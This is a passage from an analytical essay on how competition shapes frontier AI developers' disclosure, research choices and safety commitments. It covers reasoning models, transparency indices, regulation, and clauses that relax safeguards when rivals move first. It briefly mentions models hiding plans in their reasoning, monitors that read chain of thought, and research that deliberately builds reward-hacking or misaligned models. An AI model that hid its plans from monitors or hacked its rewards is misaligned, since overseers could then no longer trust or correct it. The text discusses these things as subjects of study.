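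*What Is Reasoning*, a 2026 blog post, observes that closed models still usually hide their reasoning, while open-weight models reveal it. It also mentions a recent paper on extracting the hidden text from closed models, so hiding it offers only partial protection. Rivals can also train their own models on the visible answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic argued that they were taking its capabilities and that models copied this way might lack its safeguards.

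When developers hide a model's reasoning, outsiders have a harder time checking whether it contains plans that the model's answers don't mention. Developers can partly make up for this by publishing how well their own monitoring works. OpenAI, the first company to hide its models' reasoning, has published a useful measurement of this kind. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), an audit of what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI disclose, singles out OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the first report on a standard model release to state how much a monitor gains from reading the chain of thought.

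### Paper review at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind kept publishing important research for longer than OpenAI did. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with seven current and former scientists, that DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing. Researchers now needed several approvals to publish, and certain papers had to wait six months, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) relays the scientists' explanation that the company wanted to protect its edge in AI.

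Six months is a long time in this industry. With a median lead of seven weeks, the best model would change three or four times during the embargo:

26 weeks ÷ 7 weeks ≈ 3.7.

By the time an embargo ended, the paper would be much less useful to a rival, though DeepMind's researchers could still take scientific credit for it. An embargo therefore lets a developer protect its lead while giving up fairly little, and it harms the public less than permanent secrecy would.

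More troublingly, DeepMind reportedly held back some papers because of their findings. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, these included work in which Google's own models performed worse than others, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. The first kind would have embarrassed Google without teaching rivals much. The second is harder to explain as competition, since publishing a rival's weaknesses would presumably help Google. DeepMind may have wanted to avoid a public quarrel, or to give OpenAI time to fix the problem. The reporting relies on unnamed sources, and nobody outside the company knows how many papers the rules have stopped.

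### What the Transparency Index measures

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a broader measure of what developers disclose. A group based mainly at American universities scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, giving a point for each item a company discloses clearly enough. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest edition, in which 34 indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover how people use it. The index measures only disclosure, so a company with a dangerous model can still score well.

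| Edition | Companies | Where the information came from | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | Public sources | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | Reports that the companies submitted | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | Reports from 7 companies; public sources for the other 6 | 41 | 95 |

The method changed with each edition, so the sharp rise and fall in average scores may not reflect similar changes in transparency. In 2024 companies could earn points with information they had never published, and they did so on about 17 indicators each. In 2025 the researchers replaced 55 of the 100 indicators and left nine unchanged. They also made some indicators stricter and added companies that disclose little, such as xAI. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), which was reporting the 2025 edition in October 2026, advises caution about the fall for this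 reason.

The companies' individual scores are a better guide than the average. Anthropic lost five points and Google six, which could easily be due to the new indicators. Anthropic also didn't submit a report in 2025, and companies that submit one tend to score higher. OpenAI lost 14 points, Meta 29 and Mistral 37, and falls that large are more likely to be real. Wan and colleagues also found that some companies had stopped disclosing certain information. The Israeli developer AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

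The breakdown by subject is more informative about competition than the totals. The next table gives the share of indicators that four developers met in 2025.

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size and make-up of the training data | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Computing power | 0% | 0% | 11% | 44% |
| Basic facts about the model, such as its size and design | 25% | 0% | 0% | 75% |
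| Risks | 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Safeguards built into the model | 80% | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| Monitoring after release | 57% | 71% | 43% | 0% |

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed a fair amount about risks and almost nothing about how they made their models. DeepSeek did roughly the reverse, disclosing much more about how it built its models than about what might go wrong with them.

IBM scored 95 and disclosed that its Granite model had cost about $10 million to build. Its score shows that a company can be almost completely open if it chooses, but IBM isn't competing for first place. Wan and colleagues found that the developers of the models thought to use the most computing power were the most secretive about it, and suggest that companies see it as a competitive advantage.

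Newer evidence shows no return to openness. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), a summary of Stanford's AI Index, reports that developers released most of the notable models without their training code, usually through an API. *Silent Updates* (2026) scored nine providers on what they disclose about changes to a model after its release. The providers earned 44% of the available points on average, with OpenAI scoring highest and Meta lowest.

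### Open publishing as a strategy

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai publish model weights, and often detailed papers on how they trained them. In a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, argued that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage when technology changes this fast, and that the lasting advantage is a team that keeps learning. He also thought publishing earned his researchers respect and helped attract talent.

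A follower also has less to lose. Suppose that keeping a method secret delays rivals by four weeks. A leader that earns an extra $50 million a week from having the best model gains

4 × $50 million = $200 million

by saying nothing. A follower earns no such premium, so it gains nothing from the delay, but it would still get recruits, users and outside improvements by publishing. Two companies with the same discovery and the same values could therefore make opposite choices.

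Alibaba has a further reason to release its models for free. It runs a large cloud business, and the models bring in customers who rent its computers to run them. Chinese developers may also lose few foreign sales by releasing weights, since they have fewer advanced chips for serving customers abroad. They also benefit from one another's openness, as Z.ai did when it built GLM-5 using DeepSeek's method for processing long texts.

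If this explanation is right, followers should publish less as they catch up, but the evidence is mixed. Alibaba has kept some of its strongest models, such as Qwen3-Max, closed. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in 2024 that openness did little harm to Meta's business because the company didn't make its money by selling access to models. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released, and gave safety as the reason. But Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro even though the model is close enough to the frontier to take customers from the leaders.

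Open publishing continued in 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that on 1 September the four highest-ranked models were closed and the next four were open-weight. It also reports that a major American lab returned to open weights that summer. This was probably Meta, which released the open-weight model Muse Glimmer in August.

Developers that release open models are also selective about what they publish. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Outside researchers gain a great deal from open weights, but they can't use the weights to find out what data a model was trained on.

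### What developers publish about safety

Safety research should be easier to publish than other research. A developer loses little if a rival adopts its test for deception, and may gain if the rival then avoids an accident that would have damaged the whole industry's reputation. Publishing goals can also help a company keep to them. Anthropic says in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that it wants its public targets to act as a "forcing function" on its own departments, and that it hopes other developers will publish theirs. The roadmap also records when the company misses or drops a target. In May 2026, for instance, Anthropic postponed part of a long-term security project from May to September.

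Delaney and colleagues counted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 were about better ways to train models from human feedback, 19 were about interpretability, ten about robustness (how models cope with unusual or hostile inputs) and nine about safety evaluations. The remaining 11 covered five other topics. Two topics had no papers: the risks from AI systems interacting with one another, and ways to control a model that may be misaligned.

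These figures are out of date. Delaney and colleagues found only one paper in which researchers deliberately created a misaligned model to study it, but developers have since published several, including MacDiarmid and colleagues' work on reward hacking. The count also leaves out unpublished research, and Delaney and colleagues give several reasons why a company might keep safety work private. Some of it makes models more useful as well as safer, so publishing it would help rivals commercially. Research on defeating jailbreaks can show attackers what they have to get around. Sometimes researchers don't want to spend the time writing a paper.

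A count of papers also leaves out system cards, the reports on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. These matter more to the public in the short run because they cover models already in use. In spring 2025, several were late or missing. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March without one. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reports that a spokesperson said on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google still hadn't published it a week later. When it appeared in mid-April, an AI governance expert called it "meager", according to a headline on Fortune's *DeepMind Technologies* page.

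OpenAI released its Deep Research system in February and published the system card weeks later. In April it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying the model was not a frontier model. Google gave a similar reason for not publishing a card with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it described as experimental, although the public could already use it. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that 60 British politicians signed an open letter that August accusing the company of violating its safety commitments.

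Competition probably contributed to these delays, but the delays don't show that a company skipped its tests to save time. If Google had finished testing before the release, as it said, it only needed to write up the results, which would hardly have set it back against its competitors. The delay suggests that publishing the report was a low priority. That is still a problem, because outsiders can't tell whether a company ran a test if it doesn't publish the results.

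A company can also publish on time but leave things out. Anthropic redacted parts of its roadmap for reasons that included "protecting sensitive IP" and keeping details of its defences from attackers. In its public note, Anthropic doesn't say which reason applies to which redaction, so a reader who finds a safety plan thin can't tell whether the company is withholding a defence, a trade secret or both. Anthropic shares the full version with all full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps to choose the board.

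### What the law now requires

California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Larger developers must also have a safety framework, and each report must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. The state can fine these larger developers up to $1 million for a violation. A delay like that of Gemini 2.5 Pro's report would now risk a fine if the model was large enough. However, the law exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, so a company might still try to avoid the requirement by calling a release "experimental".

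The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter applies to the most capable models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is one of these.

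| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice and AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| For the public | Safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | Summary of the training data; shortened safety framework and model report where these help to assess or reduce risk |
| For the authorities | Regular summaries of the risks from internal use; serious incidents | Full safety framework and model report; technical details on request; serious incidents |
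| What a company may leave out in public | Trade secrets and details that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards |

Both sets of rules let companies withhold information from the public to protect trade secrets. Under SB 53, a company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the information, and keep the full version for five years. That is more than Anthropic's note on its roadmap provides.

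The EU rules cover much of what developers score worst on in the Transparency Index. Regulators can ask for a model's size, training compute and energy consumption, but rivals don't see the answers. The rules go further on training data, requiring developers to publish a summary that covers even data they would prefer to conceal.

On the assumption used earlier, Kimi K3.1 Pro's pretraining took roughly 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold but well below California's. California may therefore require a closed leader to publish more about its risks than an open-weight competitor must.

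Reports on new releases also contain little information about models that a company uses only internally. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that developers disclose these models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance, partly in public and partly in private reports to regulators. As companies rely more on unreleased models for their own research, more of the important information will probably be in the private reports.

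### Competition, misuse and legal risk

OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons for withholding details from its GPT-4 report and for hiding o1's reasoning. Anthropic gave the same two reasons for withholding information from its roadmap. Readers can't tell from these statements alone which reason mattered more, but it helps to consider who could use the withheld information.

Frontier developers disclose almost nothing about their models' energy consumption, the number of chips used in training or the size of the training data, although this information would be of little use to a criminal. They are more open about risks and defences, where the danger of misuse is more obvious. Eight of the 13 companies in the 2025 index described how they prevent the theft of their models' weights, including Anthropic and Google, which had declined to disclose other information for security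 reasons. This suggests that fear of misuse is not the main cause of secrecy, since it should make companies more secretive about defences than about energy, chips or data size.

Developers that release their model weights have already let rivals copy the model, but they still hide their training data. Competition may be part of the reason, since a rival could use the data to build a better successor. Fear of copyright suits is probably a larger reason, and it affects open and closed developers alike. Wan and colleagues make a similar point about risk reports, which can expose a company to claims from people its model has harmed. Companies seldom cite fear of lawsuits, perhaps because admitting it would suggest that they have something to hide.

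In a few cases, concern about misuse explains a developer's decision not to publish better than competition does. OpenAI held back GPT-2 when it had no language model to sell, and released it within nine months. Publishing details of how a developer blocks requests about biological weapons would help the people it wants to stop, and this reason for withholding information will become stronger as models become more dangerous.

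The hardest cases arise when a company says that secrecy keeps less careful developers from catching up. One test of this claim is whether the company will show the same information to people who can't build a rival model, such as regulators and evaluators bound by confidentiality. A company that fears only misuse or copying should have little objection if it trusts them to keep the information secure. If it still refuses, it is more likely worried about embarrassment, legal claims or new rules. Anthropic and OpenAI have both partly passed this test by admitting evaluators, though each withheld some material from them.

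## What competition does to the choice of research

When a new kind of model leads the rankings, rivals can see that a line of research has paid off, even if the developer keeps its methods secret, and they move people and computing power to it. They also have new test scores to beat, and customers start asking every supplier for whatever the new model does well. If leading gives a developer this influence, a careful company might use it to steer the field towards methods that are easier to make safe.

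### How reasoning models spread

The clearest case began on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. It also published charts showing that o1's accuracy kept rising with more reinforcement learning and more time to think. OpenAI kept the training method secret, but the charts gave competitors a strong hint about where to spend money.

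Much of what rivals needed was already public. In February 2024 DeepSeek had published a training method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model writes several answers to the same question, and a program gives each a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes each answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

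If two of eight answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of +1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. Nobody has to judge the reasoning, so the method works best in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the result.

Other developers released their first reasoning models over the following nine months:

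| Developer | Model | Date | Weeks after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview | 20 November 2024 | 10 |
| Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview | 28 November 2024 | 11 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 19 December 2024 | 14 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | 23 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 24 |
| Nvidia | Llama Nemotron | 18 March 2025 | 27 |
| Mistral | Magistral | 10 June 2025 | 39 |

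The earliest followers had probably started work on reasoning before o1 appeared, and their first attempts were weaker. The newsletter Understanding AI judged that Google's December model wasn't quite as good as o1. DeepSeek's full R1, released in January, matched o1. DeepSeek's paper reported that R1 scored 79.8% on the same AIME problems OpenAI had chosen, compared with 79.2% for the finished o1.

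Because R1's method was public, it then influenced what other developers researched. The Decoder's *Deepseek-R1 triggers boom in reasoning-enabled language models* reports that many groups tried to replicate R1 and that Meta reportedly formed special teams to study it. Meta still released Llama 4 that April without a reasoning version. By then, the top three developers in Artificial Analysis' *State of AI Q1 2025 Highlights Report* (2025) were OpenAI, Google and xAI, which all had reasoning models.

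A company that ignored the new method would have paid heavily for it. On Epoch AI's index, models without reasoning have advanced by only 6 points a year since September 2024, compared with 14 for the frontier. After a year, a developer on the slower path would be 8 points behind, which at the faster pace is

8 / 14 = 0.57 years, or about 30 weeks.

The method itself may account for only part of the gap. Once developers moved their best people to reasoning models, the older kind got less attention and would have improved more slowly even if the new method were no better.

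OpenAI's choice also affected safety at other companies. Because o1 and the models that followed it reason in text, developers can monitor their reasoning. If the first successful reasoning model had reasoned in unreadable vectors instead, rivals would probably have copied that too. This supports having a careful company in the lead, but the argument is limited, because a leader can popularise a safer design only if it performs about as well as the alternatives, and rivals will drop it when a better-performing one appears.

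### Coding and automated AI research

Competition has since concentrated on programming. Anthropic released Claude Code, an agent that edits and runs software from the command line, in February 2025. OpenAI followed with Codex CLI seven weeks later, and Google with Gemini CLI in June. Anthropic did not have the best general model at the time, so a company can evidently redirect its rivals without one by finding a product customers want. By February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year.

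Coding would attract developers even without that revenue. Software comes with tests that a program can run, and the results provide the rewards that reinforcement learning needs. Better coding agents also speed up the developer's own work, including on its next model. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that all the interviewees at frontier companies said they regularly discussed AI systems improving their successors, while academics were more sceptical. People in the companies pointed to past objections that had turned out to be false. Sceptics replied that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they have to impress investors. People who believe AI will improve its successors are also more likely to join these companies, so the interviews are better evidence of what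 the companies are trying to do than of how soon they will succeed.

OpenAI has narrowed its work in other ways. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, Altman asked employees to cut back on "side quests" and focus on the core ChatGPT business before the company went public. OpenAI also dropped its Sora video app. Such cuts free people and chips for competing with other developers, but they also end projects whose value might have taken longer to appear.

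The safety concern is that this kind of competition favours problems that can be scored automatically. A team trying to make agents better at fixing bugs can measure its progress every hour, which isn't possible for a team trying to find out whether a model would stay honest in a situation nobody has tested. Coding agents may help both teams, but they help the first more.

### Whether research has narrowed

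Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, examined preprints up to 2020. They used a computer model to sort the papers into topics and measured diversity in several ways, including a standard index of concentration:

concentration = Σ sᵢ²,

where sᵢ is topic i's share of the research. Ten equal topics give 0.10. If one of them grows to half of all research and the other nine split the rest equally, the index rises to 0.28. Klinger and colleagues found that diversity grew strongly after 2012 but stagnated from 2017 on most of their measures. Research involving companies tended to be less diverse than university research, and it concentrated on deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing power.

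That study ended before ChatGPT was released. The newer *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. It measures how much the words and technical terms overlap in pairs of papers from the same year. The distance between two papers is 0 if they use the same terms equally often and 1 if they have no terms in common. The average distance barely changed in physics and mathematics, but it fell at a nearly constant rate in computer science.

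Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the fall to researchers concentrating on deep learning and generative AI. However, their sample covers all of computer science, so AI's growth could explain the result even if AI research itself stayed just as varied. If AI grows from 20% of papers to 50%, the chance that two random papers are both about AI rises from 4% to 25%. The timing is also evidence against blaming the recent race between companies, since the decline began years before ChatGPT and has, if anything, slowed slightly since 2021.

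A count of conference papers shows a much sharper change after ChatGPT. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, analysed 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences. Fewer than 340 a year had a keyword containing "language model" up to 2022, but 3,720 did in 2025. Their share therefore rose from under 4% to about 19%. The conferences also grew, so the number of other papers went from about 8,400 in 2022 to

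19,800 − 3,720 = 16,080 in 2025.

Other research almost doubled but fell as a share of the total. The keywords miss papers that use language models without naming them as a topic, so the true shift was probably larger. Some older subjects did stall. The number of papers on neural machine translation at ACL, the main conference on language processing, peaked at 64 in 2019 and has been roughly flat since 2022.

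Evidence from other collections of papers is similarly mixed. *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026) looked at three software engineering conferences, all of which published more AI papers. Two also published more papers on other subjects, while the third published substantially fewer. Across the field, non-AI work grew in only three of seven areas. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026), a study of more than 100,000 papers from 2020 to 2025, found growth in safety research as well as in agents and multimodal reasoning, so more attention to large models can also bring more research on their dangers.

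Companies have considerable influence over what academics read. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined ten AI conferences. Among papers from 2018 to 2022, 12% of those funded by industry were highly cited, compared with 2% of those that reported no funding. Industry-funded papers also cited newer work and tended to cite one another. Companies may fund the best groups, so the money didn't necessarily cause the citations.

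Rankings add pressure in some fields but not in others. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer scientists about public leaderboards of language models. Researchers in language processing felt they had to compare their results with the best available scores. Those who worked on systems, privacy or how people use computers reported no such pressure, and five of the eight had barely known the leaderboards existed. Eight interviews can only suggest where the pressure falls.

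None of these studies can separate competition from the plain fact that large language models work. A single company with no rivals would also put more money into a method after it succeeded. Competition adds something when a promising alternative takes years to develop and others can quickly copy it. Suppose such a project costs $500 million and has a 10% chance of producing a method worth $10 billion to the whole industry. Its expected value is $1 billion, twice the cost. But if the discoverer keeps only 30% of the value because rivals soon follow, it can expect

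0.10 × 0.30 × $10 billion = $300 million,

so it loses money on average. The figures are invented, but economic models that Klinger and colleagues review reach the same conclusion: companies in a race neglect research that would benefit everyone later.

### Where people and computing power went

Google's two main laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, had been developing large language models separately before Google merged them in 2023. The merger ended some duplication, but it also left one management to choose between directions that the two laboratories could previously have pursued independently.

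Meta went further in October 2025, when it cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, including jobs in its fundamental research group, FAIR, and in product and infrastructure teams. It spared the new unit building its next frontier models and kept hiring for it. The following month, Yann LeCun, who had founded FAIR in 2013, announced that he was leaving to start a company. Llama 4 had disappointed many users that spring, so Meta badly needed a competitive model when it cut long-term research.

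The best-known promise to protect safety research from this pressure came from OpenAI, which in July 2023 pledged its Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be spread over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never received anything close to this and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI dissolved the team that month.

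Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the words "to date" would have made it much smaller over time. If the company's computing power grew fivefold a year, the rate given earlier for the field, a fixed fifth of the 2023 amount would have come to

0.20 / 5 = 4%

of the total a year later, and 0.8% after two years.

In August 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin 2026) reported how much extra compute OpenAI's new monitoring uses. That compute may prevent accidents with current models, but it isn't set aside for research into aligning future ones. The overhead does show that OpenAI will devote substantial compute to safety after a serious incident. In September OpenAI put the resources it had moved to safety at 5 to 10%. That figure counts only the resources moved, so comparing it with the 2023 promise requires knowing how much safety work had before.

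OpenAI was reorganising its safety staff in the same months. In July its head of safety was reportedly leaving, and the company planned to put one executive in charge of both research and safety (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*). The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes, and made senior staff on other teams responsible for particular risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

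Combining research and safety groups could bring safety staff into decisions earlier, but it could also make it easier for a manager who is behind schedule to borrow them for capability work. An organisation chart doesn't show which happened. Regular figures on the staff and computing power assigned to safety would help, though companies would still have to decide what counts as safety work. Monitoring, refusal training and interpretability could all qualify, and some of that work also makes a product easier to sell.

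### How Qwen steers research outside the companies

University researchers mostly study models that others have built. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) notes that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024 and that Epoch AI identified none from academia. A researcher who needs to retrain a model or read its activations therefore depends on the companies that release open weights.

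Researchers who use open-weight models now most often choose Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, analysed 157,446 papers that used language models. In the first half of 2026, Qwen appeared in 62.1% of papers that used several model families and 22.0% of those that used only one. Meta's Llama had been the most common open-weight family, but its share of papers that used several families fell from 58.7% in 2024 to 41.3%. Qwen overtook Llama in total downloads in September 2025, according to *The ATOM Report* (2026).

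Qwen has been especially popular in reinforcement learning research, partly because it comes in many sizes and is good at mathematics. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found a serious problem with relying on Qwen. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO but replaced the reward for correct answers with much worse rewards. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

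| What earned a reward | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| A correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 points |
| An incorrect answer | 24.1 points |
| Chance alone, half the time | 21.4 points |
| Putting an answer in the required box | 13.8 points |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, yet they produced almost three quarters of the normal gain. They did little for Llama and for OLMo 2, the Allen Institute's open model, and sometimes made those models worse. Shao and colleagues also retested two recently published training methods, which worked well on Qwen models but often failed on the others. A researcher who tried such a method only on Qwen could easily believe it had taught the model something.

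In a revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues trace part of the effect to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can change the probability of a token. With a typical limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.10 can rise only to 0.12 before clipping removes the incentive to raise it further. A token at 0.90 would reach its limit at 1.08, but a probability can't exceed 1, so clipping never limits its increases. Random rewards push both tokens up and down, but clipping blocks more of the upward pushes on the unlikely token, so on balance the model becomes more likely to produce what it already tended to produce.

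For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that included writing Python code as part of its reasoning, although it couldn't run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers included code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, and the rest only 28.0%. After training with random rewards, more than 90% of its answers included code. But if the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, even always writing code would have raised overall accuracy by only 11.5 points, to 60.9%, so something else must account for the other ten points of the gain.

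Memorised test questions are one possible explanation for the gains from random rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen2.5 had seen common benchmarks during pretraining. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which reviews this debate, adds that the benefit of random rewards largely disappeared on newer competition problems.

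*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both explanations. It finds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's outputs are, and it reports experiments on data that it considers free of contamination. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints of the same OLMo 2 model on identical answers with identical random rewards. The checkpoints were only 5 billion tokens apart, after 3.9 trillion tokens of training, but the outcomes differed. Luck in which answers earned a reward can't explain the difference, because both checkpoints learned from the same ones. What a model has already learned evidently matters, but researchers still disagree about how.

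Alibaba presumably didn't intend to influence research this way. It released a capable, convenient model, and much of a research field drew conclusions from that model's peculiarities. Safety research depends on Qwen too. The studies of emergent misalignment and the replication of Anthropic's interpretability lens, both described earlier, used Qwen models. Claude's weights are closed, so Anthropic's lead gives it little influence over which model outsiders use for this work. A careful developer could gain some influence by releasing a smaller open-weight model, without having to build the best one. But being well known isn't enough to get a model widely used, since OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models appeared in only 6.4% of the papers that compared several families in 2026.

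### Developers that chose another direction

Some researchers have tried to avoid the product race. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and the next month co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which planned to build a safe superintelligence before selling anything. By April 2025 investors had given it $3 billion and valued it at $32 billion. Its first chief executive, Daniel Gross, left for Meta that summer, and the company still had no product at the start of 2026.

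Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that staying out of the market spared the company some difficult trade-offs. He also argued that it had more computing power for research than its size suggested, because the large companies use so much of theirs serving customers. But he was no longer certain about waiting until the end to release something, partly because he thought people needed to see powerful AI to prepare for it. The company publishes very little, so outsiders can't tell whether its isolation has led to safer methods or just less scrutiny.

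LeCun's company, AMI Labs, disagrees with the leaders about the method. LeCun thinks predicting text will not produce human-level intelligence and wants models that learn how the physical world behaves, largely from video. Such a model predicts a compressed description of a missing part of a video rather than every pixel, so it can ignore details like the movement of individual leaves. AMI Labs raised about $1 billion in March 2026, and its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, warned that commercial uses could take years.

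Both companies show that investors will fund a different direction, at least when a famous scientist leads it. Neither has had to survive on its own income, and raising money is not evidence that the research works. Large companies can also fund some variety. Google DeepMind continued to work on protein structure and simulated worlds while building Gemini. Anthropic has stayed out of image and video generation, although OpenAI and Google entered those markets. A frontier company can therefore choose not to follow its rivals, but this is much easier in a side market than on the method that determines whose model is best.

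## Safety commitments that depend on what rivals do

The pressure to keep up with rivals also affects safeguards, which take time, staff and computing power that a company could use for its next model. Safety frameworks offered a way to settle this conflict by having developers decide, before they had a finished model to sell and a competitor to catch, which dangers would require them to stop.

### The original rule

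Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 is the standard example. It defined a series of AI Safety Levels, an idea borrowed from the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The rule had four steps:

1. Anthropic named a capability that would make a model much more dangerous, such as substantial help with making a biological weapon.
2. It tested for that capability every three months, and each time a model's effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold.
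3. A model that reached the threshold needed the next level of safeguards against misuse and theft.
4. If those safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would stop until they were.

A model that passed the tests was also supposed to stay below the threshold even with six times as much effective compute. Anthropic tested at every fourfold increase, so the margin for error was a factor of 1.5 (6 / 4).

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, notes that Anthropic kept the commitment to pause in every version of its policy through 2.2. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. No public record shows that the rule ever made Anthropic stop, but Anthropic (2026) credits it with getting different departments to finish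 the third level of protections, which were ready when Claude Opus 4 needed them.

Even the 2023 version of the rule made an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 Anthropic added a much broader exception in a footnote. If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because it would then be adding little to the total risk. It would also have to acknowledge that risk and press the US government to act.

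### The clauses on competitors

OpenAI gave the same idea a more prominent place in April 2025, when it updated its Preparedness Framework. It wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks.

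OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets strict written requirements, though OpenAI might adjust them. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified good enough safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders.

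GPT-6 Astra became a test of this rule in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, and OpenAI began releasing it two days later. OpenAI justified the release by citing stronger safeguards and did not rely on a rival's weaker ones. But OpenAI itself decided that the safeguards were sufficient, so a developer can get past its own threshold without a clause about competitors.

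Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect in February 2026. In it, Anthropic argued that the risk to society depends on what every developer does, so if careful companies paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It therefore separated what it planned to do itself from what it recommended for the whole industry, and wrote that it couldn't commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

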